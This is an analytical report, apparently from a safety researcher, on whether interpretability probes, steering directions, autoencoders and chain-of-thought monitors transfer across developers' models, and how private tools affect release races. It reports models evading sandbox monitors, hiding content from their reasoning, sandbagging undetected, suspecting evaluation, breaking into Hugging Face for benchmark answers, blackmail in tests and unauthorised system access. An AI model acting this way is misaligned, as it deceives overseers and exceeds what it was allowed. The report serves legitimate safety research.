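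Syed (2026) tested a tool closer to that purpose in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. He trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. One symptom was code in the models' answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction from its activations removed the code from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers. In six of the 12 pairings of one model with another model's direction, subtracting that direction removed the code from between 13 and 46 answers.

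But random directions of the same length did about as well as the borrowed ones. Within a single model, random directions had done almost nothing, except perhaps in Gemma. Syed concludes that the borrowed directions have a real effect that isn't specific to misalignment, perhaps because the receiving models are easy to disturb. He recommends that auditors build a separate probe for each model.

Several differences might explain why Armstrong and colleagues got better results. They fitted their maps on thousands of prompts, while Syed used 115. They worked in the middle layers of most models, and Syed in the last. They also gave every direction a standard length, whereas Syed seems to have kept whatever length the map produced. If a translated direction is very long, the random comparison direction is equally long, and either could disrupt the model's usual behavior simply because of its length.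 Until someone repeats Syed's experiment with better coverage and standard lengths, it is unclear whether misalignment is harder to translate than refusal.

Small models may also be harder to steer with borrowed directions. Armstrong and colleagues cite Agarwal (2026), who found that steering across models worked for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. In their own tests, the two recipients below that size had refusal recoveries of 97% and 102%, so being small is not always an obstacle. They also cite Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who moved steering directions between models of up to 3 billion parameters. One direction stopped a model from responding to a secret trigger planted in it. Oozeer and colleagues fitted each map on data from the task itself, which would have given it good coverage.

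Some concepts transfer poorly even between models from the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred directions between two Gemma models. Each direction was meant to make a model reply in a particular language instead of English. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as the recipient's own, but for others it hardly worked at all. The researchers evaluated the maps used for the transfer on mostly English web pages. If they also fitted the maps on such pages, poor coverage of some languages might explain the failures.

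Probes may work better than steering directions when translated between models. Sadeghi and Becker used three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and fitted maps on neutral text only. A translated probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the recipient's own probe. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by standards the researchers had set in advance. The sentiment probe in the Houston study similarly kept about 80% of the above-chance accuracy with the general map. A monitor only has to read activations, so it might be among the easier tools to share.

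A translated direction can work without closely resembling the recipient model's own. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), translated directions for emotions changed how models responded to images even when their cosine similarity to the recipient's own directions was only 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Researchers therefore have to test what a borrowed tool does rather than judge it by resemblance. In the same experiments, mapping directions between models did not help every pair of models.

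Further training can make steering directions less reliable, as it did with the probes that Duan tested. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared ordinary chat models with versions of the same architecture trained to reason at length. A direction that controlled cognitive biases in the chat model did not work reliably in the reasoning model.

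Finally, some models may be hard to connect at all. *One Adapter Pair per Model* found that, with its shared format, probes trained on four models worked almost as well on a fifth. But it had first screened the candidate models by fitting a map from each one to a Llama model and checking how often the map could be used to match a text's activations to the same text among 4,096. The models it kept scored at least 90%, while the others scored at most 5%. A rival's model could fall into either group, and the average over compatible models doesn't measure the risk that it is incompatible.

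### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a direction or a probe to look for one thing in a model's activations, and a sparse autoencoder to try to list everything the activations represent at some point in the model's computation. Most individual activations respond to many unrelated topics, but any one text involves only a few of the concepts that a model can represent. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model writing about omelettes, which will represent eggs but probably not relativity.

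The autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active. No one specifies which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, people or language models label each feature, for example "idioms" or "fraudulent emails", based on the texts that activate it most. If a rival could reuse these features, it would not have to repeat the training or the labelling.

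Researchers who train autoencoders on two models separately can match only some of the features. This is limited evidence that the models use different concepts, because two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points also disagree about most features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one set of features for four models at once, each with about 1 billion parameters and from a different family. The shared features captured 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separately trained autoencoders. Each shared feature also responded much more similarly across models than features matched after separate training.

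A new model can join later without changing the features or their labels, because its owner trains only the parts that translate between its activations and the shared features. This is promising for sharing, but the training deliberately rewards features that work for every model. The result therefore shows only that a common set of features is possible at this size, not that each model would arrive at those features alone. Much larger models might also have important concepts that small ones lack.

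Moving an existing autoencoder to another model is harder. Chen and colleagues translated one from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, and it worked better than chance but much worse than one trained on the larger model. Part of the reason is that a small model has fewer activations, so its autoencoder can capture only part of what the large model represents. With some further training, however, the translated autoencoder reached high accuracy using 30% to 50% less computing than one trained from scratch.

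The labels can also be misleading in the original model. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether features of a Gemma model that were labelled as tracking a text's meaning still responded when the same sentence appeared in another form. They missed Serbian translations up to four times as often as English rewordings, and the labels did not indicate this limitation. A rival that used such features as a monitor could have the same blind spots without knowing it.

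### What it costs to build the tools again

If a tool can't be translated to a rival's model, the rival can rebuild it. Rebuilding probes and steering directions takes labelled examples and a little arithmetic, but rebuilding a full set of autoencoders can be a large project. To build Gemma Scope, its first public set, Google DeepMind used about 15% as much computing as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models the set mainly covered. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that these requirements limit research outside industry.

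The second set covers every layer of ten models with up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), building it involved about 110 petabytes of data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) saved some work by training the set's autoencoders on the base version of each model, then adapting them to the chat version. A developer could perhaps adapt its existing autoencoders to its next model in the same way, which would give it an advantage over a rival starting from nothing.

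But a rival investigating one concern doesn't need tools for every layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports training times for transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but imitate one step of a model's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. Training one for a single layer took about three hours on an H200, a powerful AI chip. Training five sets for all layers of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model took about 140 hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, the single layer would cost $12 and all five sets $560. Choosing good settings costs more. The researchers spent about 300 hours on experiments with one layer.

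These figures are for small models, and the relative cost could be higher or lower for a frontier model. If a full set still cost 15% as much as training the model, a developer that had spent $500 million on training would need another $75 million. A company that can afford such a model could probably afford the tools if it wanted them, but a university could not. The cost is therefore a bigger barrier to small competitors than to the companies the tools' owner is racing.

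It is also uncertain how much advantage these tools give their owner. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it hopes others will find them useful. Owning a tool that it gives away and no longer considers a research priority is unlikely to make a developer rush a release.

### How different the models really are

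Many of these studies describe their results as transfer between architectures. In most cases, the models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and how they split text into tokens. But the five families in the Houston study share the same basic design, since all are transformers that write text one token at a time. Success among them is good evidence about whether Google's tools could work on Meta's models, but it provides little evidence about whether the tools would work on models that aren't transformers.

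The closest thing to a large test on another design is *VERS* (2026), which mapped a direction from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to larger ones, including a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. At every size, the direction shortened the models' reasoning and made them express doubt less often. The researchers had to tune its strength for each model, and all the models belonged to the same family.

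The same researchers had trained a more complicated tool, which did less well. It describes the small model's activations in words and then rebuilds them from the description. On the small model, the rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variation. On two larger models, one a mixture-of-experts model, they captured only 33% to 39%, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to those models.

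Researchers have studied other model designs less. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) includes FLAN-T5, a transformer that reads its whole input with one network, then writes its output with another. Among the three models of the usual design, a learned map picked out the right activations 45% to 50% of the time. The paper concludes that moving activations between models is not always possible and depends on their architecture.

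Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill in the text over several steps, in any order. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tests a steering direction from one such model, LLaDA-8B, in an ordinary Llama model. One pair of models is too few for a general conclusion. No one seems to have tested whether probes or steering directions transfer to state-space models, which compress earlier tokens into a running summary instead of looking back at each one.

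Almost all the evidence on translation comes from transformers, so it can't show whether developers would be right to fear that a new architecture will make their tools useless. A monitor that reads only text, such as a model's written reasoning, would not need a map between models' internals.

### Who holds the activations

Most of these experiments depended on models whose weights anyone can download. Fitting a map between competing developers' models is harder, because it requires activations from both models and each developer controls access to its own. Anyone who has a model's activations could also find a refusal direction in it directly, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

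But only one of the two companies would have to disclose activations. The tool's owner could send its rival the tool, a list of prompts and its own model's activations on those prompts. The rival could then run the prompts through its own model and fit the map in private. With 5,400 general questions, 32 task prompts and 8,000 activations for each, the owner would send about 43 million numbers, which take up less than 100 megabytes. The rival would learn something about the owner's model from those numbers, including the length of its activation lists, and might learn more by studying them.

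A tool may therefore work on other developers' models while its owner still controls who can use it. This affects how long a private tool could give its owner a reason to hurry. If probes could never work on another model, the owner would keep its advantage until rivals built their own. If probes can be transferred, the owner keeps its advantage that long only by choosing not to share them.

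## Whether monitoring and testing methods work across architectures

Probes and steering directions depend on a model's activations, so they must be rebuilt or mapped to another model's activations before they work on that model. Other safety tools use only text. A test that sends prompts and examines the replies can run on almost any language model. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can also be applied easily to different developers' models, but only if those models reason in writing. In general, tools that need less access to a model's internals are less affected by a change of architecture.

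### Testing a competitor's model

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The companies checked whether the models had problems such as flattering users, trying to preserve themselves and being willing to help with misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse.

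Tests like these don't require a rival's activations, but the two companies did give each other more access than an ordinary customer gets. Both temporarily relaxed some external safeguards that could have blocked a dangerous request before the testers saw how the model itself responded. Black-box tests can therefore also depend on special access from the developer, though the developer can grant it without sharing the model's internals.

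Open software makes it easier to run the same test on different companies' models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. Its free toolkit, Inspect, keeps the test separate from the model, so a researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing a setting. In June 2026, AISI released more of the software behind its tests. Anthropic's Petri, also free, uses one model to play the users and tools in conversations with the model under test, and another to score the transcripts.

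Some parts of a test still need redoing for another developer's models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI expected. A Claude model might also do well on this set simply because the prompts weren't written to defeat it, so a fair comparison would need attacks developed against each model.

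The tool used to score a test also needs checking. When AISI built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor may still miss cases. Another developer's model might cheat in ways those examples don't cover, in which case someone would have to find new examples.

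A good test result may also be misleading. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to do so, in which case a test would run normally but give the wrong result.

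### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second language model can read these steps and raise an alarm if, for example, an agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Because the monitor reads ordinary language, it can work on another developer's model unchanged.

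The tests of how well this works can also be used on other developers' models, as OpenAI has done with its own. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets, along with code that calculates a score called g-mean². In the simplest case, this is the share of bad behaviour that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless behaviour that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of bad behaviour and leaves 80% of harmless behaviour alone scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it leaves no harmless behaviour alone.

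But the monitor's reliability depends on how the other developer trained its model. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains why OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, made these monitors its "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. OpenAI rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. If a rival punishes suspicious reasoning during training, its model might learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. The same monitor would still run on that model, but a lack of warnings would be much weaker evidence that the model was behaving well.

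Outsiders also can't run a reasoning monitor on text that the developer doesn't show. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look good, and a secondary one was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

Outsiders with access to an OpenAI model's chains of thought used them to investigate an incident, without first having to fit anything to the model. In 2026, the model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test (Mills 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the independent investigators, says in a comment quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the investigation relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

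OpenAI monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, both inside the company and among customers. The monitor receives the model's inputs, reasoning and actions, along with the results of those actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this comes at "significant compute cost". Google's probes largely avoid that compute cost.

### Why written reasoning reveals less than it did

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Test results that AISI published on 2 December 2026 suggest that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening (summarised in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026)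 reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

To measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down, researchers gave models maths problems, asked for only the answers, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技 reports that Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. An agent that can do this much reasoning unseen doesn't need to write down a simple plan to misbehave.

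The exact figure is uncertain. When Astra was released in September, AISI estimated 30 minutes but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The same group had earlier predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade, so even the low end of its new range is ahead of that forecast.

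Another of AISI's tests asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI ran a similar test. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In March 2026, OpenAI had called models' poor control over their reasoning good news for monitoring.

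These tests measure what a model can do when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often models hide reasoning in ordinary use. AISI also tested a monitor with access only to agents' actions in simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandboxes, recent models told to escape evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones did. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside text about something else. Monitoring therefore still works best on misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise.

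It matters a good deal for tied tools why the decline is happening. If it comes from one company's training methods, that company loses a tool its rivals keep. If it comes from scale, everybody loses it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, supports the second explanation. The researchers studied two rough substitutes for monitorability: what a model can do with no chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Models got better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and for N tokens it is

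exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Every developer tries to lower this number in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so no developer can easily opt out of the effect.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and that some changes of architecture improve unwritten reasoning. Companies may make different choices about each of these. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that Astra's decline is too steep to be explained by growing capability alone. It notes that Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's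 March study had found that further training reduced such control. It also suggests that Claude models may have had more control than OpenAI's earlier models because Anthropic accidentally trained on the Claude models' reasoning.

Google DeepMind has reported that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. I don't think the evidence rules out either scale or training choices as a cause. Scale probably accounts for much of the decline in monitorability at all companies, and training choices add to it at some.

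### Reasoning that never becomes text

A more radical change of architecture could leave a reasoning monitor with nothing to read. In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model runs some of its layers several times on the same text. Take a transformer with 100 layers, which performs 100 steps of computation in sequence before writing each token. If it runs the middle 50 layers three times, it performs

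25 + 3 × 50 + 25 = 200

steps instead, without any more parameters. More of the thinking then happens between one readable token and the next.

Writing lets the model carry out a much longer chain of steps. Each token becomes an input for later ones, so with 1,000 tokens of reasoning the 100-layer model can carry out a chain of up to 100,000 steps, which passes through readable text 1,000 times. A model that fed its activations back into itself instead of writing tokens could run an equally long chain without any text. AI researchers often call this kind of reasoning neuralese.

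Astra doesn't do this. Pachocki said the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI disputes that the technique explains the drop in monitorability. Several critics who had expected something much worse softened their views after his statement. AISI interviewed 25 experts about the longer-term risk for its May 2026 report, which is summarised in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason in activations will become dominant.

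If such architectures became dominant, developers could still run black-box tests and watch what agents do. But investigators would lose the explanation for an agent's actions, and a monitor would have to recognise a harmful plan from its first harmful steps.

### Monitors built on activations

Probes read a model's activations rather than its text, so they might become more useful if models reason without writing out their steps, which would make text monitors less useful. Google already uses probes in its products, though it has to refit or map them when a new Gemini model has different activations.

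Recurrent depth would complicate probing, because a layer that runs three times produces three lists of activations per token instead of one. A probe trained on the first pass might not work on the third, and if the model could vary the number of passes, the developer would also have to decide which ones to read. Nobody knows yet how much worse probes would work in practice.

OpenAI was still developing activation monitors in September 2026. Pachocki describes combining them with chain-of-thought monitoring as work in progress, and Astra's system card lists them among the alternatives under investigation. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now". If these accounts are right, Google had deployed a kind of tool that OpenAI was still developing, although Google had also published its designs.

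Researchers disagree about how soon activation monitors could replace reading a model's chain of thought. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon predicted that within a year some of these monitors would, at any given cost, be at least as good as reading the reasoning. Greenblatt thought this could happen, but mainly because the reasoning might lose almost all its value. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and rejected the idea that losing it would be acceptable because interpretability will replace it.

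Part of the disagreement is about what each tool is for. A probe scores something its builders thought to look for and could find examples of, while investigators reading a transcript can notice a motive nobody anticipated. A company that replaced its text monitor with good probes could catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as before but be worse at discovering new ones.

### Pressure to keep readable reasoning, or to drop it

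A developer that bases its safety case on readable reasoning has a reason to keep an architecture that produces it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it hasn't specified, without new ways to show that its models' alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations.

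A rival that relies less on reading its models' reasoning might gain by giving up readable reasoning. Nathan Calvin, another commentator quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects other companies to discover recurrent depth soon and fears that some will put efficiency first. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether developers will stop at a little recurrent depth if more works better. It argues that companies will tend to preserve too little readable reasoning because the benefits go to everyone, not just the company that preserves it.

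The payoffs from the earlier worked example give an idea of when dropping it would pay. Winning is worth 100, losing 20, and a disaster costs each developer 200. Suppose two equally matched developers both read their models' reasoning, and that this lowers the winner's risk of disaster from 0.30 to 0.15. Each developer can expect

½(0.85 × 100 − 30) + ½(0.85 × 20 − 30) = ½ × 55 − ½ × 13 = 21

If one developer drops readable reasoning for better performance, its own risk goes back to 0.30 and winning is worth only 10 to it, so it would be worse off even if it were certain to win. But if it thinks monitoring lowers the risk only from 0.30 to 0.25, keeping readable reasoning is worth −5 and dropping it is worth 45w − 35, where w is its chance of winning afterwards. It gains by dropping readable reasoning if w is above two thirds. The danger therefore comes mostly from developers that think the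 monitor does little, and there will be more of them if the monitor really is getting worse.

There is some evidence of restraint. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that OpenAI uses much less recurrent depth than it could, partly to protect the chain of thought. Yet OpenAI, which has bet most openly on readable reasoning, is also reported to have adopted a technique that weakens it. A developer can be tempted to do this even without a reckless rival. The evidence about rivals so far consists of warnings, and no frontier developer is known to have given up readable reasoning to get ahead.

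Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting about Astra. If competitors falsely believed that OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning, they could do the same. Korbak and Jasmine Wang, both then at OpenAI, called for the leading companies to commit to not building models that reason in neuralese. Their colleague Joshua Achiam objected that the chain of thought is too fragile for the whole industry to base its safety work on. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that companies should not break a tool now just because it might break eventually, when nothing can replace it.

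The decline could affect release dates as well as architecture. In the worked example, when both developers share a tool that keeps working, each deploys now if it thinks its rival is more than 31% likely to go first. If the shared tool works on today's models but not on later ones, the value of waiting drops from 85 − 98q to 70 − 83q, and the threshold falls to 15/83, or 18%. The prospect of losing a tool can therefore lead a developer to release sooner, even when its rival has the same tool.

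In his essay, Pachocki says he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. OpenAI had released Astra three days before he published the essay, after finding that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol but better aligned.

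## What developers keep private and how they decide to release

If private safety tools lead developers to race, we would expect developers to keep useful tools from rivals, rely on those tools when judging whether a model is safe, and release models sooner as a result. There is some evidence that they do the first two, but very little that they release sooner. The state of a safety tool doesn't always determine when a model is released. For example, OpenAI released Astra even though the company's main monitoring method worked less well on Astra than on earlier models.

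### Withheld research

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a mid-2025 post, suggests several commercial motives for withholding safety research, or safety hoarding, but expresses uncertainty about how much they explain. Business customers value safety and reliability, so a developer that published its methods would lose a selling point. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, for example by discouraging it from earning high scores in training without doing the task as intended. A developer that expects stricter laws might save its methods until rivals are struggling to comply. One that expects the public to care more about safety later might hold back its results until then to attract more attention.

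Other motives for keeping work private have more to do with embarrassment. If a technique is too expensive to use, publishing it invites people to ask why its inventor doesn't use it. Describing an unsolved problem can also bring bad publicity. One reader of the post recalls that the press vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model resorted to blackmail. Another reader thinks Anthropic's marketing invited the criticism.

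Only some of these motives support the claim that private tools speed up releases. A technique that a developer finds too expensive to use doesn't protect its models, so it gives the developer no reason to release them early. An unpublished report of a flaw, if anything, gives the developer a reason to wait. So proof that a company withholds safety research would not show that it has a tool that gives it an edge.

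The author thinks more innocent explanations, such as lack of time, probably account for most unpublished work. Much safety engineering consists of small improvements that nobody considers worth a paper. Some secrecy also protects the public. Publishing a working method for bypassing a released model's safeguards would help attackers, and publishing some interpretability results might help developers build more capable models. Some people even worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

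Current and former OpenAI staff seem to disagree about how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen mostly saw work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Gao also admitted that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and a former policy researcher said it had become harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

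The best evidence of a commercial motive for withholding research concerns Google DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than competitors' models. But the embargo was not specific to safety tools, and in 2026 Google DeepMind published the designs of the probes it had built for Gemini.

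A prominent Anthropic staff member told the post's author in late 2023 that the company would publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it didn't publish everything. A lead researcher later said much the same, adding that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

This testimony comes from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and most of it is more than a year old. The author suggests tracking what share of each company's published papers are about safety. A falling share would suggest secrecy, although overwork could also explain it.

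### Checking a claim that rests on a private tool

An outsider can test some private tools without learning how they work. Suppose a developer says that its monitor misses at most 5% of attacks. An evaluator tries n new attacks, and the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate were 5% or more, the chance of this result would be at most

0.95ⁿ

which falls below 5% once n reaches 59. So 59 attacks without a miss would be fairly strong support for the developer's figure. A claimed miss rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks. Either result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and Google's probe did far worse on attacks disguised as narratives than on others.

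Outside evaluators have more often worked from developers' own reports. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's. In one, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only this report, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

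In August, Anthropic published a much longer case in its *Risk Report* (2026), part of which considers whether a misaligned model could do serious harm inside or outside the company. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that its monitoring and other restraints would probably prevent a catastrophe if a known fault appeared. It thinks these restraints are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has failed to notice severe misalignment that affects everything a model does.

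In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

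The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's tools, and a rival deciding whether it had fallen behind might have done the same. Withholding signs of weakness differs from the usual worry about safety hoarding, which is that a company will hide a tool that works well.

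The verdict also suggests that private tools weren't yet what made Anthropic's models safe enough to use. That could change quickly, because each more capable release weakens the argument that the models are too limited to be dangerous, and safeguards would have to make up the difference.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

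METR saw much more evidence for its next assessment, but the public saw less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since evidence of what speeds up Anthropic's research could show rivals how to speed up theirs. So a company can have a respectable reason to withhold the facts that outsiders most need.

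Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

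### When the owner is wrong about its own tool

A developer with full access to a tool can still misjudge it. According to a blog post also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. The classifier was meant to guard against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of that risk upward. The gap resembles the most worrying case in the worked example, where an owner deploys early because it trusts a tool that doesn't work. Nobody has shown that Anthropic released a model sooner because of this classifier, but the company had plainly been too confident.

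Anthropic found another gap while preparing to share records with an outsider. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

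Anthropic volunteers a lot of unflattering information. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several of the company's August disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed its models' written reasoning to a lot of grading pressure during training, so when a reasoning monitor raises no alarms, that is weaker evidence that Claude is behaving well. Outsiders couldn't have known about this pressure unless Anthropic had disclosed it.

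### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people from METR had started by mid-October, with company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that it was redacted and say whether the missing material was important to a finding.

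Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some of it would help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. If this succeeds, a company could keep a tool private and still have an outside evaluator confirm that it works.

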